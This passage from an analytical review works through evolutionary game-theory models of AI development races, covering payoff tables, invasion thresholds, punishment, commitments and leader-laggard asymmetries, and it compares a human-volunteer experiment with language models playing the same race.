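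The published payoffs also imply that CS and AU can coexist. A lone CS developer in an AU population earns 2, while the others earn 2(1 − p_r), so CS can always invade. When p_r is below 0.50, AU can also invade a CS population, because a lone AU developer earns 2(1 − p_r), which is more than the 1 that CS developers earn. A large population then settles at an AU share of 1 − 2p_r. At a setback risk of 0.4, 20 per cent of developers are AU, but 36 per cent of race entries are unsafe because CS developers retaliate whenever they meet an AU rival. The rare-mutation method is least reliable when there is a stable mixture like this. If retaliators face setbacks, the mixture disappears and one strategy takes over.

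### Drift towards unconditional safety

AS and CS developers behave identically as long as nobody skips precautions, so they earn the same, and either can replace the other by chance. A single AS developer in a CS population takes over with the neutral probability of 1/Z. The same kind of tie allowed Mice to spread among Retaliators in Maynard Smith and Price's simulations.

In the late race, this drift can undo a convention that AU could not previously invade. At p_r = 0.55, an unsafe developer earns 0.9 per round against a CS rival, which retaliates, and 1.08 against an AS rival, while safe developers earn 1 from each other. The first unsafe developer therefore earns more than the safe developers only once AS developers exceed about 56 per cent. The drift is not visible before that point, because everyone is still following precautions.

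Failed invasions slow the drift because each attempt to cut corners temporarily gives CS developers a higher payoff than AS developers, which makes others more likely to copy them. Against an unsafe rival at this setback risk, a CS developer earns 0.9 even when it faces setbacks itself, while an AS developer earns only 0.6. A convention that nobody has challenged for a long time may therefore be weaker than one that has recently defeated a challenge. An outside observer would have trouble telling the two apart, because nobody can tell from a record of universal safety how many developers would respond to a violation.

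### A single unsafe round

Fernández Domingos and Han add a fourth strategy, Conditionally Antisocial Safe (CAS), which skips precautions in the first round and then copies its rival. They included it to help interpret the choices of volunteers who played their race game, but it is also an invader that poses a serious problem for unconditional safety.

Their race differs from the base model in two ways. It lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards it has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, regardless of the developers' progress. The average length is nine rounds. The developer who is ahead at the end wins 100, and tied developers split the prize equally. Only a winner or a tied developer can suffer a setback, which wipes out its earnings. The probability of a setback is the treatment's maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that developer was unsafe.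 A developer who finishes behind keeps its income from the rounds, however often it was unsafe.

If AS and AU are the only strategies, two AS developers each expect a payoff of 59, from half the prize plus nine rounds at 1. An AU developer would expect 121.6 against an AS developer if setbacks never happened. Universal safety is therefore a Nash equilibrium when the maximum risk is at least 1 − 59/121.6, or 0.515. Universal corner-cutting is an equilibrium up to 0.921, so both conventions can persist between 0.515 and 0.921, as in the early race. The threshold for safety is lower than the base model's 0.67 because the end date does not depend on the developers' pace, so speed helps an unsafe developer win the prize but does not bring it sooner.

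When CAS is available, AS is not an equilibrium at any of the maximum risks studied. The next table shows each strategy's expected earnings over the whole race, calculated from the published rules at a maximum risk of 0.9.

| Own strategy | Rival plays AS | Rival plays AU | Rival plays CS | Rival plays CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS | 59 | 5 | 59 | 9 |
| AU | 12 | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| CS | 59 | 17 | 59 | 22 |
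| CAS | 97 | 7 | 47 | 7 |

In a population of AS developers, an AU invader would earn 12 while the others earn 59, so the convention looks very secure against AU. A CAS invader, however, would earn 97. It skips precautions in the first round and advances one and a half steps, then sees that its rival is safe and takes precautions for the rest of the race. It finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Its chance of a setback averages about 12 per cent even at this maximum risk. Fernández Domingos and Han describe such a win as almost risk-free, which slightly understates the risk in a five-round race, where the chance of a setback is 18 per cent.

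The same cheat works in the base model's early race, where AS was stable above a setback risk (p_r) of 0.67 in the earlier sections' calculations. A developer who is unsafe for one round out of about 100 finishes half a round before an AS rival and takes the prize. At p_r = 0.75, its probability of a setback is less than 1 per cent, and it earns about 1.0 B/W, compared with 0.5 B/W for each of two safe developers. The 40 per cent invasion barrier at that risk therefore protects AS only against developers who skip precautions in every round.

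Invaders could still succeed against AS developers if winning required a bigger lead. If developers half a step apart shared the prize in Fernández Domingos and Han's race, a single unsafe round would benefit an invader only at maximum risks below 0.18. But an invader who played two unsafe rounds would be a full step ahead and would still expect a payoff of about 86 at a maximum risk of 0.9. An AS developer never responds, so an invader can choose the smallest lead that wins.

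A CS developer responds to the first unsafe round by being unsafe in the next, while the CAS developer copies the CS developer's earlier safe choice. From then on, they take turns being unsafe. The CAS developer is half a step ahead after every odd round and level after every even one, so it wins some races and ties the others, but it has to be unsafe in about half the rounds. At a maximum risk of 0.9, its expected payoff is 47, less than the 59 that CS developers earn from each other. At 0.6, its expected payoff is 61.6 and it can invade. By the same calculation, CS starts to resist invasion by CAS at a maximum risk of about 0.65.

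At a risk of 0.9, CS is the only equilibrium among these four strategies. It can also invade an unsafe population at that risk, where a lone CS developer has an expected payoff of 17 and its rivals 7. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer who ends behind in this game never faces the setback draw. The CS developer is unsafe from the second round on but stays half a step behind, so it collects the higher income from unsafe rounds without the risk.

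This escape resembles the omission in the late-race matrix, except that Fernández Domingos and Han state it as a rule of the game. The rule is reasonable if a setback means losing a prize already won, as when a product recall ruins the market leader, but less so if skipping precautions can cause an accident at any developer. If losers faced the same risk, the lone CS developer's expected payoff would be only about 3, less than that of its AU rivals, and AU would be a second equilibrium at 0.9.

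Even with the rule in place, CS is not an evolutionarily stable strategy, because AS ties with it. A CAS invader gains once about a quarter of the safe developers are AS rather than CS. The convention at 0.9 therefore depends on something that keeps AS rare, such as repeated attempts by CAS developers to exploit it.

### How the result changes with selection and mutation

Fernández Domingos and Han computed how often each strategy appears in the long run in a population of 100. With a selection intensity of β = 2 and a mutation rate of μ = 0.01, AU is the most common strategy when the maximum risk is below about 0.2, CAS when it is between about 0.2 and about 0.6, and CS when it is higher.

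The change from AU to CAS makes little difference to safety. A CAS developer cheats only once against AS, but two CAS developers both start unsafe and then copy each other's unsafe choices for the rest of the race, so they behave exactly like two AU developers. An invasion by CAS can therefore produce a population that is unsafe throughout the race. When Pham and colleagues reconstructed the model at its main settings, 99.2 per cent of choices were unsafe at a maximum risk of 0.1, 98.0 per cent at 0.6 and 1.9 per cent at 0.9.

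AU and CAS earn the same against each other, so which is more common depends on how they do against the few developers trying a safe strategy. Against CS, AU earns more than CAS at a maximum risk of 0.1 (107 compared with 87) but less at 0.6 (47 compared with 62). If AS and CS are equally common among those few developers, CAS starts to earn more than AU at a maximum risk of about 0.22, close to where the more common strategy changes in the published sweep.

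This order holds across a wide range of β and μ. Stronger selection concentrates the population on one strategy at each of the three maximum risks, and the results change little once β exceeds 1. More mutation spreads developers more evenly over the four strategies. With β = 0.1 and μ = 0.1, AS remains rare when any one of the other three strategies is removed from the model.

The payoffs here are totals for a whole race, so β = 2 makes learners respond very strongly to differences in payoff. A learner copies a role model nine times out of ten if the role model earns 1.1 more. The settings that best fit the volunteers' choices are β = 0.01 and μ = 0.05. At that β, the role model would have to earn 220 more to be copied as often, and no two strategies differ that much in expected earnings. The model's clear division into AU, CAS and CS therefore describes developers who respond strongly to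 differences in payoff. With the best-fitting settings, all four strategies persist, and AS is unstable only in the sense that imitation works slightly against it.

### Punishers and rewarders

Instead of skipping precautions itself, a safe developer could also respond to an unsafe rival by slowing it down, as punishers do in the incentives study by Han and colleagues. Punishment makes a safe convention harder to overturn, but it has the same weakness as retaliation by CS developers. Punishers and AS developers earn the same while everyone is safe, so the population can drift from punishers to AS. AU developers can then replace AS developers, and punishers can replace AU developers, which produces a cycle among the three strategies.

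Punishment can also work too well. Suppose it takes 1 off the unsafe developer's pace and 0.3 off the punisher's. The unsafe developer then slows from 1.5 to 0.5. The punisher moves at 0.7, so it soon overtakes the unsafe developer and wins. Punishers can then displace AU at any setback risk, including risks below 0.33, where developers would earn more if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

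They compare punishers with developers who always take precautions and pay to speed up rivals that do the same. Two such rewarders finish sooner than two ordinary safe developers, so they have more to lose from abandoning their convention. If a reward adds s_β to the rival's pace and takes s_α off the rewarder's, rewarders are risk-dominant over AU when

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

With s_β = 3 and s_α = 1.5, the threshold at s = 1.5 is 0.44. However, AS developers accept the help without returning it, so they always displace rewarders, and AU can then displace AS. Rewarders remain rare, but they help the population move from unsafe to safe development. They do not cause over-regulation at low risk, because AU can still invade the AS developers who replace them. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the setback risk is unknown and punishment when it is known to be high.

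### Commitments before the race

Conditional safety (CS) fails in the early race because a developer using it learns a rival's intentions one round too late. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who can declare their intentions beforehand. An agreement to take precautions holds only if both rivals accept it. A developer who accepts and then skips precautions can be punished, but one who refuses can be openly unsafe without penalty.

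The model has five strategies:

- AU-out refuses to commit and is openly unsafe.
- AU-in commits and then skips precautions anyway.
- AS-out refuses to commit but always takes precautions.
- AS-in commits and keeps its word, but does not punish. Without an agreement, it is unsafe.
- PS behaves like AS-in but also punishes rivals who break an agreement.

AU-out is the most common strategy when setback risk is low, PS when it is intermediate, and AS-out when it is high. Each of these outcomes is close to the one with the highest payoff for developers as a group. The main reason is that PS skips precautions from the first round against a rival who refuses to commit, so it never falls half a step behind.

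If we ignore the cost of committing, two PS developers in the early race earn 1/2 each, in units of B/W. When a PS developer meets an AU-out developer, each earns q/2. PS therefore does better than AU-out whenever q is below 1, which at s = 1.5 means p_r is above 0.33. This is exactly the range where universal safety gives the higher payoff. Below that risk, AU-out prevails because nobody punishes it for refusing to commit, and over-regulation disappears. Han and colleagues found the same pattern at β = 0.1, 1 and 10. They also found similar results when an outside institution did the punishing, although a weaker penalty reduced unsafe development less in the dilemma zone.

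The arrangement makes safety conditional on who else has signed. If 10 per cent of developers are AU-out and the rest are PS, 19 per cent of race entries are unsafe, because PS developers also drop their precautions when their rival refuses to sign. The arrangement also requires a way to penalise developers who sign and then cheat. When punishment slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some AU-in developers persist.

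Han and colleagues did not test a developer who signs, skips precautions once and then behaves safely. If the punisher responds for one round, the outcome depends on the same half-step lead as before. A penalty that slows both developers by 1 leaves the cheat ahead to win the prize. If it slows the cheat by 1 but the punisher by only 0.3, the punisher moves 0.2 steps ahead and wins instead. To deter a single early violation, a penalty must therefore take away the whole lead that the violation gained, not just stop further violations.

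## Leaders, laggards and who copies whom

The calculations so far give rival developers equal chances of winning. Real developers differ in chips, money and engineers, so if everyone follows precautions, the same few will usually win. A developer who expects to lose such a race has less reason to follow precautions.

### What each role has to gain

Biologists analyse unequal contests by giving the contestants roles, such as territory owner and intruder. A strategy specifies what to do in each role. *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (Selten, 1978) shows that only strict Nash equilibria are evolutionarily stable in such games, so a strategy is stable only if a lone deviator does worse in either role.

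Geritz (2011) proves in lecture notes that a stable strategy cannot tie with a mutant when players have roles, though it sometimes can without them. Suppose a mutant behaves differently from the others only when it is the laggard, and earns the same as they do. As the laggard, it always races against a leader, and mutant leaders behave like any other leader. Its earnings therefore don't change as mutants become more common, so the tie remains.

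A stable strategy therefore cannot randomise. This changes the result for the altered race in which a safe developer collects the prize after its rival's setback. At p_r = 0.60, that race settled with a quarter of developers unsafe. If developers can tell who is slightly ahead, this mixture is no longer stable, even if being ahead does not affect their chances. They could instead settle on "safe when ahead, unsafe when behind", or on the reverse, and half of all race entries would then be unsafe.

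In the standard early race, suppose that the leader wins with probability 0.8 when both developers are safe, and that an unsafe developer always overtakes a safe one. (The 0.8 is illustrative.) In units of B/W, the leader earns 0.8 in a safe race and the laggard 0.2. Either of them would earn q, the risk-adjusted speed, by skipping precautions alone. A developer whose chance of winning a safe race is w therefore stays safe only if w > q, that is, if

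p_r > 1 − w/s.

At s = 1.5, two equal developers stay safe if the setback risk is above 0.67. When one is ahead, the leader stays safe above 0.47, but the laggard does so only above 0.87. The safe convention is stable only if both stay safe, so the risk must exceed 0.87. The formula also covers races with more developers. With five equal developers, the threshold is 0.87, and it rises to 0.97 if one of them has only a 5 per cent chance of winning.

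If both developers skip precautions, the leader earns 0.8q and the laggard 0.2q. When the setback risk p_r is above 0.33, q is below 1 and both earn less than in a safe race, so even the laggard prefers that both take precautions than that both skip them. At p_r = 0.75, the laggard raises its earnings from 0.2 to 0.375 by skipping precautions alone, and the leader's earnings fall from 0.8 to zero. If the leader then skips precautions too, it earns 0.3 and the laggard earns 0.075.

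Developers might instead lead in some races and trail in others. If each role is equally likely, the average payoffs of Always Safe (AS) and Always Unsafe (AU) are the same as in the original table, so the 40 per cent invasion barrier at p_r = 0.75 still holds against AU. But developers now have a third strategy, which is to skip precautions when behind and take them when ahead. In a population of AS developers, a developer using this strategy averages (0.8 + 0.375)/2 = 0.59, more than the 0.5 that the others earn, so the strategy can invade. AU can then invade a population that uses this strategy, because an AU developer averages 0.34 there while the others average 0.19. The safe convention can therefore fall in two stages, even when AU developers are too few to invade it directly.

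### Learning from one's own kind

Some developers may never change roles. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) models this with a separate population for each role and derives a counterpart of Fudenberg and Imhof's rare-mutation result. With separate populations, leaders race laggards, but each developer copies only others in its own role.

In a group of three leaders and three laggards, all initially safe, with p_r = 0.75 and a selection intensity of β = 10 in units of B/W, one unsafe laggard converts the other two laggards with probability 0.83. Once all the laggards are unsafe, one unsafe leader converts the other two leaders with probability 0.95. Among six identical developers, one defector converted everyone with probability 0.28. Laggards have no invasion barrier of their own because they never race each other, so as long as the leaders stay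 safe, skipping precautions benefits the first laggard as much as the last.

Even at p_r = 0.90, where safety is stable in both roles, an unsafe laggard converts the other two laggards with probability 0.19, which is below the neutral value of 0.33 but still a considerable risk. The leaders stay safe in the meantime, although they now lose every race.

The result changes if laggards also copy leaders. At p_r = 0.75, an unsafe laggard earns 0.375, more than a safe laggard's 0.2 but less than a safe leader's 0.8. If it compares itself with the leader, it will probably return to taking precautions, mistaking the benefits of a head start for the benefits of safety. In a large population with equal numbers in each role, after the first laggard defects, the next change is a return to safety with probability 0.57 if developers copy across roles and 0.15 if they copy only within their own role. Copying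 leaders protects the safe convention here, but it would spread unsafe practices just as well if the leaders had adopted them.

A laggard that understands its position will compare itself with other laggards. Grafen, a zoologist at Oxford, made a related argument about animals. When reproduction depends heavily on winning contests, an animal that always loses under a convention has no incentive to respect it. In the race model, the laggard's threshold approaches 1 as its chance of winning a safe race approaches 0.

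### Leads that speed cannot close

The example assumes that cutting corners is always enough to overtake, which is implausible if the leader is far ahead. Suppose instead that an unsafe laggard overtakes a safe leader with probability v. Its threshold becomes

p_r > 1 − w/(v × s).

With w = 0.2 and s = 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.87 to 0.73 if the laggard overtakes half the time, and to 0.56 if it overtakes 30 per cent of the time.

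In a race without luck, an unsafe laggard needs 67 rounds to finish a race that takes a safe developer 100, so it can overtake any safe leader with a head start of less than 33 rounds. Ignoring the small payoffs earned in each round, the laggard gains by skipping precautions at any setback risk below 1, because it is sure to lose if it stays safe.

A leader with a head start of more than 33 rounds wins whatever the laggard does. The laggard can then compete only for the income from each round, so it is effectively in a late race even though the leader is close to the prize. With the late-race payoffs used earlier and no detection, the laggard stays safe when the setback risk is above 0.58. If outsiders detect unsafe work half the time, that threshold drops to 0.17. Detection can therefore restrain a developer that can no longer win, even in an early race.

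The leader also can't lose the prize to a laggard, so it compares only its own outcomes from finishing safely and unsafely. It stays safe when p_r is above 0.33, even if every laggard is unsafe, so it is no longer stable for every developer to be unsafe.

Moderate leads are therefore the worst for safety, because the laggard is unlikely to win a safe race but can still win an unsafe one. Which leads count as moderate depends on the technology. If a new shortcut raises s from 1.5 to 2, a laggard 45 rounds behind becomes able to catch up.

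### Developers with many rivals

Developers can also differ in how many rivals they have. A company that sells AI for medicine, law and defence takes part in more races than a specialist, and more competitors watch it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, by Cimpeanu and colleagues, studies this by placing Han and colleagues' race on networks. Each developer races its neighbours, adds up its payoffs and copies neighbours by the Fermi rule. The only strategies are AS and AU.

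They compared four kinds of population:

- a well-mixed one of 100 developers, where everyone races everyone
- a square grid of 1,024, where each developer has four neighbours
- a scale-free network of 1,000, grown by linking newcomers preferentially to developers who already have many links
- another scale-free network of 1,000, grown by linking each newcomer to both ends of a randomly chosen link, which produces many triangles

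Developers in the scale-free networks have four links on average. The early race uses the same payoff values as the earlier examples, but with β = 1. Every developer starts with a randomly assigned strategy. Each simulation on the scale-free networks ran for 10,000 generations, with 25 runs on each of ten networks of each type.

The grid, including a version with eight neighbours, gave almost the same results as the well-mixed population. The scale-free networks had markedly less unsafe development across most of the early race's dilemma zone, and the triangles reduced it further. Cimpeanu and colleagues chart the reduction but give no overall figure. It was greatest towards the upper end of the zone, at setback risks such as 0.65 and 0.78. There was little or no reduction at low risks within the zone, where Cimpeanu and colleagues still recommend regulation.

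Hubs drive the improvement, as in the prisoner's dilemma simulations described in the section on conformity. At a setback risk of p_r = 0.50, q = 0.75, and an unsafe hub with k links earns 0.75k (in units of B/W) while its neighbours are safe, but only 0.375k once they have all copied it. A safe hub with k safe neighbours earns 0.5k. The unsafe hub earns less than the safe one once two thirds of its neighbours are unsafe, and may then copy it if the two are linked. At a setback risk of 0.40, this happens only once 89 per cent of its neighbours are unsafe, which may be why networks help so little at low risks.

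The safety benefit of scale-free networks depends on adding up each developer's payoffs across all its links. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided that total by the developer's number of links, the scale-free networks behaved much like the well-mixed population, and in part of the late race they were less safe.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected (the hubs). In the early race's dilemma zone, unsafe development fell sharply as hubs were made safe, then more slowly as less connected developers followed, and soon levelled off. In the late race, hubs otherwise prefer to be unsafe. Making just the largest hub permanently safe, one developer in a thousand, was enough to make the whole population safe in most runs, even at setback risks where developers would have earned more by being unsafe.

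The tests of permanently unsafe developers used only a well-mixed population, where committing 10 per cent of developers to either strategy had very little effect on the rest. The effect of an unsafe hub on a safe convention has to be worked out from the payoffs. At p_r = 0.50, the unsafe hub at first earns more than every safe hub of its size, and nearly every neighbour that compares itself with it will copy it. If it stays unsafe, it still earns 0.375 per link after all its neighbours have turned unsafe. It then earns more than any safe hub with fewer than three quarters as many links, and can convert such a hub if they are neighbours. At p_r = 0.75, the safe hub must have fewer than three eighths as many. A permanently unsafe developer at the largest hub could therefore do far more damage than its share of the population suggests, though simulations would be needed to show how far the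 damage spreads.

Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that inequality among firms and nations could help governance, and suggest increasing the diversity of connections to ease the race. Their evidence supports this only for inequality in connections. In their model, all developers start each race level and gain the same speed from skipping precautions, so none are laggards in the sense used above. If a few developers have both more rivals and better odds, the two kinds of inequality have opposite effects. The result is also hard to apply to frontier AI, because six companies that all compete with each other form a complete network without hubs.

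### Developers who look ahead

Imitators react to what others have earned. Several economic and strategic models from 2026 also include a leader and a follower, but they assume that developers or governments anticipate their rivals' responses.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. Racing raises a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that harms both. The cost of the catastrophe, C, is measured against the value of a safe win, which is 1. Facing a rival that pauses, a state also pauses if

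C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (rival's chance of winning) − 1.

Here W is the winner's advantage, not the number of rounds. It ranges from 0, if the loser does just as well, to 1, if the winner takes everything. σ measures technological uncertainty. The chance of winning is a state's chance when both states make the same choice. The next table applies the thresholds to the earlier odds, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

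| Chance of winning if both are safe | Race model: stays safe above p_r = | Roussel and colleagues: pauses if rival pauses above C = | Pauses even if rival races above C = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (leader) | 0.47 | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 (equals) | 0.67 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 (laggard) | 0.87 | 3.1 | 14.8 |

In both models, the laggard needs the strongest reason to hold back. The models differ in how a leader responds when the laggard races anyway. In the race model, a safe leader that a laggard can overtake earns nothing, so it always does better by skipping precautions too. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning pauses against a racing laggard once C passes about 1, because it will probably win anyway and its own victory would then be safe. The laggard races until C reaches 3.7. Roussel and colleagues call the outcome between these two values "Subversion".

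Moderate leads are also the most troublesome in this model. Roussel and colleagues associate an unavoidable mutual race with near-parity. By their own formulas, however, and with the values used in the table, mutual racing is the only stable outcome up to C = 1.6 at parity, but up to C = 3.1 if the leader's chance is about 79 per cent. (At parity both states may still race at higher costs, but a mutual pause is then stable as well.)

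In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, slower than a firm's top speed of 1, and both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge. If the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. If it is intermediate, racing and "pacing" can both be equilibria. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium but permanent racing is not.

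In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower always races, while the leader slows down and lets it catch up. Both then advance no faster than safety knowledge, provided they are not already too far ahead of it. A racing follower adds no danger, because only the more advanced firm's capability counts towards the risk. In the evolutionary model, by contrast, a laggard catches up by skipping precautions, which is dangerous at any level of capability. Fudenberg and Koh confirm that the laggard races, but they don't treat this as a breach of the convention. In practice, whether it is a breach depends on how a lagging developer can catch up: by spending more, or only by testing less.

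A laggard with foresight may stay safe because it expects leaders to retaliate. At p_r = 0.75, the laggard in the worked example earns 0.375 until leaders respond and 0.075 afterwards, compared with 0.2 if it stays safe. If it weights all periods equally, defection is worthwhile only if the response takes more than 42 per cent of the time it cares about. At p_r = 0.50, the threshold is 8 per cent. An imitator does not anticipate retaliation and defects in both cases.

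The time rivals take to respond is therefore critical. When Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed period before deployment, a firm that breaks the pace gains a lead that lasts even after its rival begins to race. At intermediate risk, pacing survives only if the hidden period is short enough. Using the profit and discount rates from one of their examples, with g = 0.5 and a constant disaster rate, the longest hidden period that pacing can survive is about four times as long when the disaster rate is 0.8 as when it is 0.6. They suggest that placing outside evaluators inside companies could shorten the hidden period. A similar effect appears in their related model *Racing to Ruin* (2026), in which a firm that stops cannot restart. If each firm quickly learns that the other has stopped, it gains very little by holding out longer.

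Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses illustrative figures to estimate response times for a pause between two countries. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from the leader's know-how and there is less to learn as the gap closes. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years a secret effort would close the same capability gap in 5.7 months. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

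A laggard that is six months behind the leader but has as much computing power would catch up in 4.4 months. As the worked example shows, a stronger laggard has more reason to keep to the convention because it has a better chance of winning a safe race. But if it breaks the convention, the leader has less time to respond.

Even when developers look ahead, the unsafe outcome of mutual racing remains an equilibrium in Gan's model, and in Fudenberg and Koh's at low and intermediate risk. Foresight can even make the safe convention collapse sooner. In the worked example, a leader who expects the laggard to defect at p_r = 0.75 will skip precautions before the laggard acts, because it would gain nothing by staying safe. A leader who imitates would keep following precautions until it saw someone else do better without them.

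## What experiments and developers' conduct can show

The thresholds and takeover probabilities calculated so far depend on assumptions about how developers respond to payoffs and to each other. There is little direct evidence about these assumptions. In the most relevant experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han ran the race with human volunteers. The volunteers' choices were far from the model's predictions for developers who follow payoffs closely.

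### Volunteers in a two-company race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Their main analysis covers 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Each participant represented a company and ran a single race against one rival. In every round, both chose safe or unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

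In each round, two safe companies earned 1 each, and two unsafe ones earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, it earned 2.4 and its rival 0.6. The prize for winning the race was 100, worth £2. The maximum setback risk, which applied to a winner that had been unsafe in every round, was 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. The last column of the table gives the evolutionary model's predictions under strong selection (β = 2), from Pham and colleagues' reconstruction.

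| Maximum setback risk | Volunteers | Average share of unsafe choices | Evolutionary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 105 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 136 | 0.56 | 0.02 |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 0.9 than at 0.6, and expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither. The sample was large enough for the results to suggest that unsafe play fell by no more than about ten percentage points between 0.6 and 0.9, whereas the model with strong selection predicts a drop of 96 points. The volunteers kept cutting corners even though, at the highest risk, a winner who did so 56 per cent of the time had a 50 per cent chance of losing everything.

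Unsafe choices were somewhat more common at a maximum risk of 0.1, but this comparison is less reliable. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 0.1 group later, after seeing that many people began with an unsafe choice and then reacted to their rival. About 69 per cent of this group were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the 0.6 group and 43 per cent of the 0.9 group. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference in unsafe choices is not statistically significant.

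When the data didn't support their hypotheses, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose unsafely after their rival did. In one regression, a rival's unsafe choice multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by 2.4, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 70 per cent. The estimate depends on the method. In a regression that lets both players' last choices and their positions interact, the factor is 1.9 for someone who was safe in the last round. In a regression that gives each pair its own baseline, the factor falls to 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

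Because players were paired at random, at least some of them must have reacted to their rivals. Otherwise, a rival's last choice would not predict a player's next one. But it is hard to tell from a regression who is responding to whom. A player who intends to be unsafe throughout may provoke the rival into an unsafe choice and then carry on as planned, so the player's later unsafe choices look like responses to the rival's.

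The evidence on falling behind, which gave the article its title, is weaker. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each additional step of lead lowered a player's odds of making an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. For players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated relationship is reversed, and a larger lead goes with more unsafe play. The experiment therefore only modestly supports the argument that laggards have the most to gain from skipping precautions.

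### What the fitted selection intensity means

With the mutation rate fixed at μ = 0.05, Fernández Domingos and Han's four-strategy model best matches the volunteers' choices at a selection intensity of β = 0.01, far below their reference value of 2. At a maximum risk of 0.9, an Always Unsafe (AU) developer among Conditionally Safe (CS) ones expects to earn 12, while the CS developers expect 59. Yet at β = 0.01, an AU developer that compares itself with a CS developer switches to CS with a probability of only 62 per cent.

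If β = 0.01 described real developers, payoffs would matter much less than in most published race results. Relative to the size of the prize, this β is a tenth of the value that Han and colleagues use most often. A lone unsafe developer in the earlier example of six developers at p_r = 0.75 would take over only slightly more often at β = 0.01 than under random copying.

But the fit does not measure how strongly people respond to payoffs. If copying ignored payoffs, the four strategies would be equally common on average. Each strategy has a counterpart with safe and unsafe swapped, so exactly half of all choices would be unsafe. The volunteers' averages of 56 to 64 per cent are much closer to one half than to 99, 98 or 2 per cent. Confusion about the rules, differences in taste, or strategies missing from the model could all produce such averages, and any of them would give a low fitted β.

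The volunteers also could not copy a more successful strategy, since each ran only one race and saw no other pair's results. The fitted β therefore summarises how far their choices are from the model's sharp predictions. The mutation rate is even less informative, because Fernández Domingos and Han chose it to represent noise rather than estimating it.

### Why reacting to a rival is not an invasion

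The experiment shows how people behave within a race, but it does not test an invasion, which requires an established convention and a population in which strategies can spread. Many volunteers were unsafe in the first round, so there was no convention to invade. Each volunteer met one rival and had no later race in which to use what they had learned. The invasion barrier and the fixation probability concern what developers do after comparing the results of many races.

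Matching a rival's unsafe choice may even stop an invasion. At a maximum risk of 0.9, CS developers resist Conditionally Antisocial Safe (CAS) invaders, who start unsafe and then copy the rival, in this way. The invader and its CS rival are each unsafe for about half the race, but the invader earns less than CS developers earn from each other, so nobody has a reason to adopt its strategy. An observer who saw only the choices could easily mistake this successful defence for the start of a collapse.

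A direct test would need groups of perhaps 20 or more volunteers who race repeatedly against changing rivals and can see what others earn. Once a group had settled on safe development, the experimenters would introduce a few people told to develop unsafely, and vary their number. The payoffs would have to make safety stable, because at a low setback risk a single defector should be enough to overturn the convention. The test would also show whether people copy high earners, retaliate or follow the majority.

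### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had language models play the race. Their pilot tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by presenting the same rules through several stories. In the version about technology, the model never chose unsafe development at any of the three risk levels. In the other versions, between 0 and about 33 per cent of its choices were unsafe. The pilot shows no sign of the sharp change from unsafe to safe development that the evolutionary model predicts.

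Pham and colleagues caution against treating this as a failed test of the theory. The evolutionary model predicts how common each strategy becomes under selection and mutation. The pilot instead records the choices of a language model that follows a prompt and plays against copies of itself, and no strategy spreads or dies out. They also limit their findings to the models, prompts and settings they tested.

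Qwen also could not reliably follow the race, so an absence of unsafe choices is weak evidence that it weighed the risk. In a separate test it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a new round only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. In the pilot, which used the letters P and Q for the two actions, several of the stories changed the model's choices when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe, although the game was the same.

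Seven other models differed widely in how often they chose unsafe development. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose it 17 per cent of the time and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano's rate of 54 per cent was close to the human average of 56, but it played differently from the volunteers. A rival's last move was the best predictor of a volunteer's next choice, but it helped little in predicting GPT-5.4-nano's.

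Claude Opus 5's behaviour did change sharply with risk. It was unsafe in nearly every round at a maximum risk of 0.1 and almost never at 0.9. Its average unsafe rate was 33 per cent, so it can have made few unsafe choices at 0.6, where the evolutionary model predicts 98 per cent. Claude therefore switched to safety at a lower risk than an evolving population would. It did so without any selection between strategies, so a sharp change with risk is not evidence of an evolutionary process.

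Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies. The evolutionary models imply that safety should be harder to sustain with more competitors. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose steadily. However, adding companies also changed the round payoffs and the prompt length, so these races do not isolate the effect of competition.

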